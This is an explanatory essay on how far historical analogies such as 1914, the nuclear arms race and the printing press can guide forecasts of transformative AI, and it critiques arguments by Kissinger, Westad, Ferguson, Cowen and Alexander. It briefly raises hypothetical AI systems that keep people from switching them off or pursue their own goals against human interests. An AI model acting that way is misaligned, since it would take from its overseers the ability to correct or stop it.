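# Historical analogies for anticipating transformative AI, and how far they can be trusted

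## What a historical analogy is and why AI forecasts rely on them

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past case resembles a present or future one in some respects, it will resemble it in a further respect. The past case is called the source case, and the present or future one is the target case. When the subject is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the target case is something nobody has built yet. Writers have taken their source cases from the spread of farming, the industrial revolution, the atomic bomb and the tobacco industry. Another common source case is Europe in 1914. In the usual telling, a continent confident of peace was in a general war within five weeks, although Europeans may not have been so confident. People who fear that AI could bring a comparably sudden disaster cite this as a precedent. A "1914 analogy" is any argument that a present danger resembles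 Europe on the eve of the First World War.

### What "transformative AI" means

Some definitions of transformative AI compare it to past events. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it as future AI whose effects would match or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two years later, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defined it by radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, without comparing them to a past event. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found these and other definitions too vague to argue with. They proposed three levels, the lower two defined by comparison with particular technologies and the highest by comparison with whole revolutions.

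| Level | What changes for good | Past counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, with higher productivity across the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The long-run measures of human welfare and progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

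The levels differ in how broad and how large the change is, but at every level it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however much will, knowledge and resources it had. A country that tried to give up electricity now would lose its hospitals and much of its trade, and very many people would die.

For forecasts of upheaval, the relevant sense is Karnofsky's, which is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. It matches the bottom row of the table. Not everyone uses the term this way, and an author who follows Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone may call AI "transformative" when it changes society no more than electricity did.

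The definition compares only the size of the impact, so AI could matter as much as steam power but develop and spread differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that no single technology clearly caused a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which came from a cluster of inventions. They also note that AI might spread faster than electricity did because it can use the extensive information technology already in place.

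### Why forecasters turn to the past

Transformative AI has never happened, so forecasters have no records of past cases like those an insurer uses to estimate how often houses burn down.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that experts who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology develops over the long run. The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. AGI is still hypothetical, so the details of today's systems cannot settle what it will be like, and each camp draws on its own reading of the past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees one technology after another rising steeply and levelling off, with each rise steeper than the last, so he expects growth without a ceiling. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks the whole sequence will level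 off too. Economists have added evidence that research is getting harder. By one estimate, its productivity halves roughly every thirteen years.

Forecasts based on past trends can be badly wrong. Early in the twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would run in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis instead predicted too little growth. In 2005 he fitted internet use to a curve that levels off and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

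In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used polls of experts to try to get around the problem, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the respondents had already absorbed the same beliefs about accelerating progress. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. That is a fair reason to distrust the sample, though it does not show how any respondent reached an answer.

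Better measurement of AI systems would help, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends expanding the work of organisations such as Epoch AI and METR, which track what AI can do. It also finds that current forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines. But even a perfect measurement of a system's abilities would not show how rival governments, firms and voters will respond to them, and there is little evidence about that except how such people have behaved before.

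Policymakers are in the same position when they have to act before harm occurs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts historical case comparisons, along with modelling and simulation, among the legitimate tools of evidence-based policy. It argues for transparency by citing oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. The report adds that it does not assume AI companies have the same motives or that AI is on the same path.

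Archaeologists have long faced this difficulty in studying the past. The makers of Moche pots in ancient Peru left odd marks on the necks, and nobody can ask them why. Present-day Peruvian potters make similar marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that an analogy of this sort may be the only way to get an answer, although some archaeologists dispute even that. The answer could still be wrong even if there is no other way to get one.

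### The form of the inference

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

- Case A had features 1, 2 and 3, and outcome X.
- Case B has features 1 and 2.
- So B may have outcome X.

The features that matter in an analogy are usually relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. For example, a comparison between AI companies and the armies of 1914 could work if each company hurried because its rivals were hurrying, as each army did, even if an AI company did not otherwise resemble the German General Staff.

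The philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is a standard example of an argument from analogy. The Earth orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has a moon, and it supports life. Other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they too have inhabitants. The similarities are real, but the argument is weak because Reid had no reason to think that having a moon, or a night and a day, was why the Earth had life. If life depends on seas of liquid water, for example, then having a moon and turning on an axis don't make a planet without seas any more likely to be inhabited.

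So the shared features must be what caused the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this a formal condition in 1966, but it is too strict as a rule for all analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that lightning, too, would be attracted by metal points. He had a strong correlation but knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

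A single historical episode cannot show a correlation. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914 without the alliances to see whether the war still comes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which warn that they have a sample of one and no direct counterfactuals. An argument from one source case therefore depends entirely on its causal claim, which needs detailed evidence about who did what and why.

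An analogy isn't strong just because the two cases have many similarities. In 1993 Christopher McKay suggested that simple life might exist on Mars, since microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer planet was probably the better home for life, so the shared cold weakens the argument. Under Paul Bartha's 2010 account of analogy, anyone arguing from an analogy must state clearly how the features and the outcome are connected in the source case. They must also have reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

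An argument that passes both tests may support the conclusion that an idea deserves serious investigation, or that it has a particular degree of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these conclusions because there is no reliable way to get from the first to the second. Someone can say that a sudden breakdown like that of 1914 is worth planning for without claiming that it has a one-in-five chance of happening. A good deal of confusion about AI forecasts comes from mistaking one kind of claim for the other.

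### Four uses, and what would refute each

People put past cases to four uses, and evidence that demolishes one use can leave another untouched.

A possibility argument uses a past case to show that something can happen. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. A laboratory finding can therefore become a weapon that upsets relations between great powers within seven years, so it is a mistake to dismiss rapid change from AI on the grounds that technology never moves that fast. One sound case is enough to support this argument, and a long list of slow technologies does not refute it. A critic would have to show that the episode did not happen as told, or that some specific obstacle rules out the same thing for AI. The argument is hard to refute because it shows only that rapid change is possible, not that it is likely.

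In a mechanism argument, the writer makes a stronger claim, that the same causes will produce the same result again. Many writers on AI reason this way from the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side's fear of falling behind pushed both forward. One model in Hatz's review, by Stafford and colleagues, combines that fear with a feature of patent races, the advantage of being first. In the model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The model also finds that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. A critic can refute a mechanism argument by showing that the supposed cause did not produce the outcome in the source case, or that a step in the causal chain is missing from the target case. Scholars in the review tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because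 AI is a technology with uses across the economy and not a weapon. That is true, but it refutes the argument only if AI's wide usefulness also removes the pressure to rush, and it may well not.

A frequency argument relies on an estimate of how often something happens, which requires many cases. The economist Robert Ayres, whose work Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use, identified five major technological transformations, the first beginning in 1770 and the last in 1983. That is an average of one about every 53 years, so a forecaster might put the chance of another starting in a given decade at a little under one in five. But Ayres also treated the first two together as equivalent to the first industrial revolution, and counting those two as one raises the average interval to 71 years. A single exception cannot refute a frequency estimate, but missing cases, arbitrary dividing lines, or a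 good reason to place AI in a different reference class (the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes the frequency) can.

The last use is the policy argument, which uses a past case to show what should be done. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international oversight body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Evidence that the policy worked poorly in its original setting, or that it worked because of something AI lacks, would count against such a proposal. Hatz found critics making both objections, pointing out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules and that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

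Failures can also inform policy, provided they are explained correctly. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the plan was never adopted. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they warn that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe give a longer list of causes, including excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If secrecy was the main cause, a fairer offer made just as secretively might also fail.

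### The July Crisis in outline

In 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy were allies. Russia and France had their own alliance, to which Britain was more loosely attached. The dates that follow come from the historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, published by 1914-1918-online.

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary presumed that Serbia was behind the killing. On 5 July Germany assured Austria-Hungary of its support, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with forty-eight hours to reply. Serbia agreed to almost all the demands, but Austria-Hungary rejected the answer and declared war on 28 July. Russia, which saw itself as a protector of Slavic peoples, had begun preparing to mobilise on 26 July. By 1 August Germany and Russia were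 at war. German troops entered neutral Luxembourg on 2 August and neutral Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day. Historians call these five weeks the July Crisis.

### The order of the checks

Readers can test a comparison between AI and 1914, or any other historical episode, with the following steps, in order. If the comparison fails an early step, the later ones are often unnecessary.

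1. What does the author want the comparison to show? The four uses need different evidence, so nothing else can start until this is clear.
2. Did the episode happen as told? If many Europeans expected a war, an argument built on their surprise collapses before AI comes into it.
3. Does the mechanism carry over? This means naming the causes that operated in the source case and looking for each of them in the target, differences included.
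4. Which cases did the author leave out? The great powers had settled several earlier crises by conference and mediation, and someone who picks only the crisis that ended in war will never notice them.
5. What forecast follows? It may be a probability, or only a reason to prepare, and it should owe more to the evidence than to the vividness of the story.

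## Working out what a comparison with 1914 is meant to show about AI

An author who compares the present with 1914 may want to show that war is possible, explain how one could start, or recommend a policy, and often does all three within a few sentences. Writing the argument out as premises and a conclusion separates these aims. It also shows what AI adds to the argument. In the versions by Henry Kissinger and Odd Arne Westad, AI adds less than one might expect.

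People were comparing the rivalry between the United States and China to 1914 before AI was part of the comparison. About a century after the war began, *China and America* in The National Interest noted that much commentary drew direct parallels, and quoted The Economist likening China's rise to imperial Germany's. The phrase "the 1914 analogy" also predates the current debate. *The Coming Storm*, a review of Westad's book in The Key Reporter, credits it to Miles Kahler. So when a recent author adds AI to the comparison, a reader can ask what that changes.

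### Kissinger's comparison

In May 2023 Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, told The Economist that the United States and China were in "the classic pre-World War I situation". The main passages are in a report on the interview that Bove (2023) wrote for Fortune. Put in order, they make this argument:

- Before 1914 the rival powers had little room for concessions, and any disturbance could end in catastrophe.
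- The United States and China are in that position now, and each has convinced itself that the other is a strategic danger.
- Between powers of this type, military confrontation has historically been inevitable.
- Mutually assured destruction and AI make the present case abnormal.
- So leaders have a duty to try to avoid conflict.

(Mutually assured destruction means that either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither gains by striking first.)

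Most of this is a mechanism argument that ends by recommending a policy. Its weak premise is that confrontation was inevitable, because that is a claim about every such pair of powers, and the same period has a well-known exception. The United States, like Germany, became an industrial giant in a world that Britain dominated, but Britain and the United States did not fight. Kissinger could say instead that confrontation is often the result, but he would then need a count of cases. His conclusion doesn't depend on the premise, though, because a war between nuclear powers would be so destructive that leaders ought to avoid it even if rivals like these usually stay at peace.

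Kissinger mentions AI here only as a difference from 1914. He names it alongside mutually assured destruction as a reason why the usual pattern may not hold, not as something that makes a repeat of 1914 more likely. Bove reads him roughly this way, and writes that AI may be too dangerous even to consider using militarily.

Nothing about 1914 can support that step. Mutually assured destruction restrains governments because each knows what the other could do in reply. AI would restrain them in the same way only if both believed that being ahead would not protect them. In the week of the interview, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China in AI, which suggests he thought the lead mattered.

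Kissinger's more specific fears were that machines could cause pandemics or prevent people from switching them off. On the second, he deferred to scientists who, he said, "know more than I do". Both fears need technical evidence, so disproving everything he believed about the First World War would not make either one more or less plausible.

### Westad's *The Coming Storm*

Westad, a historian at Yale, makes the comparison with 1914 in his book *The Coming Storm: Power, Conflict, and Warnings from History* (2026). He told Peter Slezkine in the Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026) that he wrote it out of irritation with people who call the present a new Cold War. He thinks today's world has several great powers instead of two, all of them trade within one capitalist economy, and ideology divides them less than it divided Washington and Moscow. He casts the United States as Britain, a leading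 power that has turned against the international system it built. China is imperial Germany (not Nazi Germany, he stresses), and Russia is Austria-Hungary, the declining neighbour to which the rising power has tied itself.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?* (2026), James Lindsay asked Westad how 2026 resembles 1912 or 1913. Westad listed collapsing globalisation, rising powers, nationalism, populism and international terrorism, none of which is a technology.

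In the book, technology matters mainly because it speeds things up. Elizabeth Samet, who teaches English at West Point, reviewed it for Foreign Affairs (republished by Kritik Bakış as *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*, 2026). She thinks the comparison draws its force from the paradox that, before 1914, fear of war led countries to prepare for it in ways that almost guaranteed it. Railways and faster battleships had shortened the time between a decision and an attack, and the generals' offensive plans undercut the diplomats' efforts to reassure. Westad expects AI to add to the pressure on political leaders and military commanders through rapid analysis and targeting and partly autonomous weapons. He also likens the mountains of telegrams in 1914 to today's real-time intelligence and constant news.

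The argument, then, is roughly this:

- Before 1914 the great powers feared one another and prepared for war in ways that made it more likely.
- Their plans for rapid mobilisation left diplomats little time once a crisis began.
- Today's great powers fear one another too, and AI will leave their leaders with less time still.
- So a local crisis could again become a general war, and governments should settle small conflicts before one does.

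This argument describes a mechanism and recommends a policy, and AI supports one step of it. Two commentators go beyond what they quote from Westad. The Economist's reviewer, reprinted as The Straits Times' *A third world war is plausible. Here’s how to avoid one*, cites him as saying that rapid mobilisation had shrunk the time for diplomacy, then adds that nuclear weapons and AI could shrink it from weeks to minutes. Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (2026), adds that AI increasingly puts some decisions beyond human reach. Both remarks may be right, but quoting them as Westad's lends a historian's authority to other people's forecasts.

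How much AI matters to the argument depends on whether a shortage of time turned the July Crisis into a war, and Westad offers other causes as well. In Feinberg, Westad and Patja (2026), *Arne Westad on ‘The Coming Storm’*, he blames the personalities of rulers who couldn't pull back when it was in their interest to do so. He told Lindsay that some people had started to think that if war was coming, it had better come now. Samet quotes him as observing that Austria's leaders clearly wanted a war against the Serbs, even if it was less clear what they wanted it for. More time helps a leader who has misread a telegram much more than one who wants the war. If leaders who wanted war decided the matter in 1914, we can learn little from the comparison about what faster machines would do.

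Retellings of Westad's book tend to blur the difference between choosing a war and starting one by accident. Westad told Slezkine that he is interested in why people choose war. But Lindsay's summary is that wars can begin without leaders necessarily choosing them, and according to the Economist review, great wars can happen by accident. Accidental war is a better parallel for AI developers losing control of a system, but it isn't obviously what Westad is describing.

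Slezkine asked Westad why China couldn't be compared instead to the United States of 1900, a distant rising power that traded heavily with the leading one and did not fight it. Westad replied that the likely flashpoints, including Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea, are in China's own region, whereas an ocean separated the United States from Europe's quarrels. This is a good reply because that difference affects how a war would start. But it also makes the comparison depend on geography, which AI does not change.

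Westad had more trouble with Slezkine's other objection, that the recent wars in Ukraine, in Iran and between India and Pakistan have stayed mostly regional and the combatants' partners have kept their distance. Westad answered that people thought the same about the Boer War and the Balkan Wars until the general war came. His answer shows that regional wars can merge into a larger one, but not that these are likely to, because on his reasoning the parallel holds whether or not a war spreads. To estimate the likelihood, someone would have to find out how often several regional wars were fought at once and never merged. Peter Apps, a Reuters journalist whose book The Economist reviewed alongside Westad's, puts the odds of another world war in the next decade at 30 to 35 per cent, but a figure like that has to be based on more than the 1914 comparison.

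Some people also argue that because trade failed to prevent war in 1914, nobody should count on it to do so now. According to The National Interest's *Are the United States and China Destined for War?* (2016), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu object that this argument treats pre-war Europe as a single unit when it should be divided into two clusters. Europe as a whole could trade a great deal while particular enemies traded little with each other, so the premise needs to be checked country by country.

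Westad wants leaders to have fast and secure means of contact, to meet regularly, and to seek temporary bargains on disputes they can't resolve. Over Taiwan, for example, the United States would promise not to support formal independence so long as China doesn't invade. Domino Theory's *Are the U.S. and China Living in 1914?* complains that the book is better at explaining the problem than at offering solutions. Several of the proposals also have little to do with 1914. Samet notes that Westad's examples of what worked include NATO's deterrence and the hotlines between leaders, which both come from the Cold War, the parallel he set out to replace.

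### Ferguson's list of disasters

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, draws on more disasters. In the subtitle of his essay *AIpocalypse Now* (23 September 2026), he says that the next 9/11, global financial crisis and pandemic are coming, and that the next world war might be.

Showing that these disasters are possible takes little argument, because each kind has already happened. But Ferguson makes the much stronger claim that three of them are coming, and each needs its own account of how AI would cause it. For a terrorist attack, AI would have to give attackers some ability they now lack. For a pandemic, it would have to remove an obstacle to making or releasing a pathogen. A financial crisis might need only too much investment in AI, whether or not the technology works. These routes have so little in common that good evidence for one is hardly any evidence for the others.

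The financial parallel is the easiest to test because Ferguson has stated it as a rule. A month earlier, in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), he wrote that a financial crisis "invariably" follows a febrile investment boom. This is a frequency argument with the frequency set at 100 per cent, so a single boom that ended without a crisis would refute it. A fair estimate of the frequency would start from a list of booms compiled without regard to how they ended.

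In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson is most alarmed by AI companies' recent disclosures about their own models. Anthropic, for instance, reported in June that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of cyber operations. The attacks of September 2001 don't make this any more worrying.

His handling of probabilities is weaker. He asked five chatbots for the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Grok's answer was about 2 per cent, Kimi's 1 to 5, Claude's well under 5 and ChatGPT's about 10. Gemini's answer gave no estimate of its own, only the range of leading researchers' views, from near zero to more than 50 per cent. Ferguson concludes that the models themselves put the chance somewhere between below 10 per cent and above 50, but none of the four estimates went above about 10, and the figure above 50 comes from unnamed researchers. Chatbots also learn from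 much of the same writing, so their answers are not independent.

Ferguson has also used the past to argue for a policy. In June, in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), he argued that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. This argument holds only if doctrine and arms control did stabilise the Cold War, and if governments could check whether a rival was keeping to a treaty on software. His Hoover paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Arms control between states would directly address the race between the superpowers, but it would reach the companies only if their governments imposed it on them.

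Then, in his August essay on science fiction, he doubted that history could help much. He wrote that no earlier innovation, from fire to the internet, had the potential to replace humans altogether. If he is right, past technologies are a poor guide to AI's largest effects, although they might still be a guide to a stock-market crash, which could happen without AI replacing anyone.

The attacks of September 2001 can also support the opposite warning. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026), published on the anniversary of the attacks and before Ferguson's list, argues that fears of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism. Lawson thinks that talk of an AI-driven "next 9/11" repeats the mistake. His argument also depends on a past case, and someone would have to show that the officials who worried about technology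 would otherwise have paid more attention to terrorists.

### What calm can prove

One argument from 1914 needs no alliances or armies, so it transfers to AI very easily:

- At the start of 1914 a general war seemed far-fetched to most Europeans.
- By August they were fighting one.
- So confidence that a disaster will not happen is no guarantee against it.
- So calm about AI is no guarantee either.

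In a passage that Samet quotes, Westad writes that people today, like people before 1914, have a deep sense that great-power war is highly unlikely, if not impossible. Lindsay likewise describes, in a Council on Foreign Relations article, a war that seemed far-fetched in January 1914 and was under way eight months later.

If the first premise is true, the argument shows that a disaster is possible even when people are calm, but not that their calm is no evidence against one. Whether it is evidence depends on how often people are calm before a disaster compared with how often they are calm when none follows.

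Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 periods ended in war, and that people were calm before 60 of those wars and during 810 of the 900 peaceful periods. Then 60 of the 870 calm periods ended in war, or about 7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all periods. Calm would then be weak evidence of safety. It would be worthless as evidence only if people were calm equally often before wars and in peaceful periods, and we cannot learn either rate from the summer of 1914.

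Samet objects for a different reason. She finds Westad's claim about complacency hard to square with his own evidence that many people expect a war, and she finds the evidence more persuasive. According to the review in The Straits Times, two in five Americans think their country will be at war with China within five years. Samet suggests that part of the claim could still be right, because people may expect a war without grasping how destructive it would be. Westad notes that less than 0.5 per cent of the world's population has experienced a great-power war. Samet's suggestion is plausible, but it describes people who don't know what a war would be like, not people who are calm about the prospect of one.

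It also isn't clear who is supposed to be calm about AI. By the time of Ferguson's September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all voiced support. Ferguson treats this sudden agreement as a bad sign because he thinks rational decisions are least likely once everybody is talking about an issue. Anyone who accepted both his rule and the argument from 1914 would have to treat both calm and alarm as bad signs, so they couldn't use public opinion to judge the danger.

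### Cowen's printing press and the replies to it

If people are so bad at seeing upheavals coming, perhaps nobody should trust those who see doom coming from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen argued along these lines on his blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Existential risk here means the risk that AI destroys humanity. His source cases are inventions:

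- Nobody at the beginning of the printing press, fossil fuels or fire had much idea of what they would bring.
- So nobody can foresee the medium-term or long-term effects of AI.
- So every specific scenario, human extinction included, is a distant possibility.
- The long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so standing still isn't an option.
- So "we should take the plunge".

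Cowen acknowledges that the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he raises the Wars of Religion as another possible harm. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some. But he distrusts long arguments about extinction. He expects people to grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, because destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society will hold together.

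Scott Alexander answered Cowen's post with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander tried three ways of turning the post into a better argument and rejected all of them.

One was that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody has any record of such visits, but that would not be reassuring. He then shows how easily people can pick a reference class to suit themselves. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk of roughly zero. But about a dozen times, he says, a species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time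 the successor wiped it out, which suggests a risk of roughly 100 per cent. The biology is doubtful, because a species that gradually evolves into another has not been killed by it. Even so, the answer depends on which class AI belongs in, and Cowen had given no reason for choosing inventions.

Alexander also considered the idea that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 per cent chance. This treats the outcomes as equally likely, with no reason to do so. By the same reasoning, a writer could push the chance that the aliens kill everyone below half a per cent just by adding more possibilities to the list, such as that they are scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium.

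The last version was that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public not to worry, but it did spread that way. He wants a number instead, and "distant possibility" is too vague to give one. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 33 per cent, and he cites a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher would put it at 5 to 10 per cent.

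These replies show that uncertainty about AI doesn't imply safety. But Alexander goes too far in adding that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone wholly ignorant about AI would then have to give 50 per cent each to "it kills everyone", "it makes everyone rich" and "it changes very little". These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities can't total more than 100 per cent. Alexander found a similar mistake in the list of a hundred outcomes.

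Other critics of Cowen's post agreed that the press, fire and nearly every other invention had turned out well, but denied that AI belongs with them. A press copies what people write, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could make plans and carry them out. Once something more intelligent than people pursues its own goals, these critics expect most outcomes to be bad for people. On that view, many different scenarios end in extinction, so calling each one distant does not show that extinction is unlikely.

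The same critics doubted that the past was so unforeseeable. Someone who watched early humans master fire might have guessed, without getting any details right, that humans would come to dominate the other animals. Such guesses are much easier to make in hindsight. Neither Cowen nor his critics offer evidence of what people in the fifteenth century expected from printing, so his opening premise is still unproven.

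He also draws conflicting lessons from history. He uses the printing press to show that nobody can predict where a great invention will lead, and then to suggest that such inventions are worth having. But he is making a prediction himself when he expects AI to do considerably more good than harm. If three past inventions are enough to support that prediction, they could also support others, including gloomy ones, and if they aren't enough, he has lost his reason for optimism.

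Cowen's best argument is that standing still is impossible, and Alexander barely addresses it. Cowen imagines a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane with no idea if it could land. He answers that everyone will soon face radical uncertainty whatever happens to AI, so they may as well get something for it. He adds that China might build the technology first. He also sees no prospect of international cooperation, given that governments can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. His critics replied that someone who must fly some day still has good reason to work on the plane beforehand, and that treating a race as unavoidable speeds it up.

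Their argument is the stronger one. Perhaps nobody can keep the world as it was, but going ahead slowly is still different from committing all at once, and the examples of fire and the printing press don't help in choosing between the two. Two failures of diplomacy are also weak grounds for ruling out a third attempt.

### The arguments and what to check

| Argument | Use | What someone would have to check |
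|---|---|---|
| Kissinger: the United States and China are in a pre-1914 situation, which AI makes abnormal | Mechanism, policy | How often such rivals fight; whether AI deters governments as nuclear weapons do |
| Westad: fear and haste could turn a local crisis into a general war | Mechanism, policy | Whether lack of time or the wish for war decided the July Crisis; whether AI shortens the decisions that matter |
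| Europeans were confident in 1914, so calm about AI guarantees nothing | Possibility | Whether Europeans were confident; who is calm about AI; how often calm comes before no disaster |
| Ferguson: the next 9/11, financial crisis and pandemic are coming | Possibility, worded as a prediction | A separate route from AI to each disaster |
| Ferguson: investment booms invariably end in financial crisis | Frequency | A list of booms that includes those that ended quietly |
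| Ferguson: AI needs arms control like that of the Cold War | Policy | Whether arms control stabilised the Cold War; whether governments could verify a treaty on AI |
| Lawson: warnings of an AI 9/11 distract from likelier dangers | Mechanism, policy | Whether fears about technology drew attention away from terrorism before 2001 |
| Cowen: nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, so take the plunge | Frequency, policy | What people at the time did foresee; whether AI belongs with past inventions; whether going slower is possible |

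## Checking whether Europe failed to see the war coming

People who say that Europe was confident of peace in 1914 may mean that Europeans thought a war between the great powers was impossible, that they thought one was unlikely that summer, or that they had no idea how bad it would be. The evidence differs for each claim. Europeans had been talking about a great war for decades, but few people outside the governments involved expected one in 1914 until the last week of July. Several writers had predicted the war's scale, but investors mostly failed to act on those predictions.

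### Confidence remembered and confidence recorded

In *The World of Yesterday*, the classic portrait of pre-war confidence, the Austrian writer Stefan Zweig remembered the decades before 1914 as a golden age of security. He wrote the memoir in exile in about 1941, during the Second World War, when almost any of those years would have looked secure. It is therefore better evidence of what Zweig had lost than of what he and his neighbours expected before 1914.

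Hindsight bias usually has the opposite effect, making an outcome seem more predictable than it was before it happened. Ferguson (2020), in *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos*, argues that people decided only in retrospect that they had seen the First World War coming. Because later memories can exaggerate either the innocence of the pre-war years or people's foresight, documents from before August 1914 are safer evidence.

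Some of those documents do show confidence. In the spring of 1914, an international commission reported on atrocities in the Balkan wars of 1912–13. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008) recounts that the commission's chairman wrote that the great powers, unlike the Balkan states, had discovered that the richest country has the most to lose by war. Henry Noel Brailsford, a British member of the commission, believed there would be "no more wars among the six great powers". He thought Europe's national frontiers were final except in the Balkans and perhaps at the edges of the Austrian and Russian empires, and the crisis that led to the war began in one of those places.

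The peace movement as a whole is harder to interpret. Governments met at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 and set up a permanent court to arbitrate disputes, and in 1910 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie endowed a foundation for international peace. These people hoped to prevent a war, which implies that they thought one could happen if nobody acted.

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from French schoolteachers. The education minister sent teachers in certain departments a questionnaire asking how the public had received the order to mobilise, and the historian Jean-Jacques Becker analysed the replies in 1977. Teachers in more than 300 communes of the Charente reported stupefaction most often, followed by surprise. Of the phrases Becker classified, 57 per cent were negative, 20 per cent calm and 23 per cent patriotic.

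The villagers' stupefaction suggests that they did not expect a war that August, but they could still have known that one was possible. A teacher in Mansle wrote that before the news came, everybody said no one would be so insane or criminal as to inflict such a scourge. People who talk like that have a fair idea of what a war would be like, and they are counting on their leaders to know it too.

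### Warnings from Engels, Bloch and others

In 1887 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, predicted a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would slaughter one another and dozens of kings would lose their crowns. The war that began in 1914 killed nearly ten million people directly and ended four dynasties. In 1890 Helmuth von Moltke, the retired field marshal who had led Prussia's armies to victory over France, told the German parliament that the next war might last seven years or thirty.

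In 1885 *The Economist* described the likely financial effects of a war, in a passage quoted by Ferguson (2005) in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*. It expected the war to draw in other powers, and it expected continental banks to withdraw gold from London. It thought that little would be needed to tip the Berlin and Paris stock exchanges into crisis, and that Russia could expect bankruptcy and possibly revolution. Most of this had happened by 1918.

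In six volumes published in 1898, the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch argued that new weapons had made war between great powers so destructive that any attempt at one would end in "the bankruptcy of nations". He concluded that war had no future. He was right about how destructive such a war would be, but wrong to think this would deter the people who decided whether to fight.

Novelists imagined German invasions of England. In *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903), two yachtsmen discover German preparations for a landing, and in Saki's *When William Came* (1913) the Germans have already conquered the country and renamed Regent Street. Ferguson also lists *The Thirty-Nine Steps* among the novels that raised the alarm before July 1914, but John Buchan published it in 1915. The slip is small, but it shows how easily a later work can be counted as an early warning.

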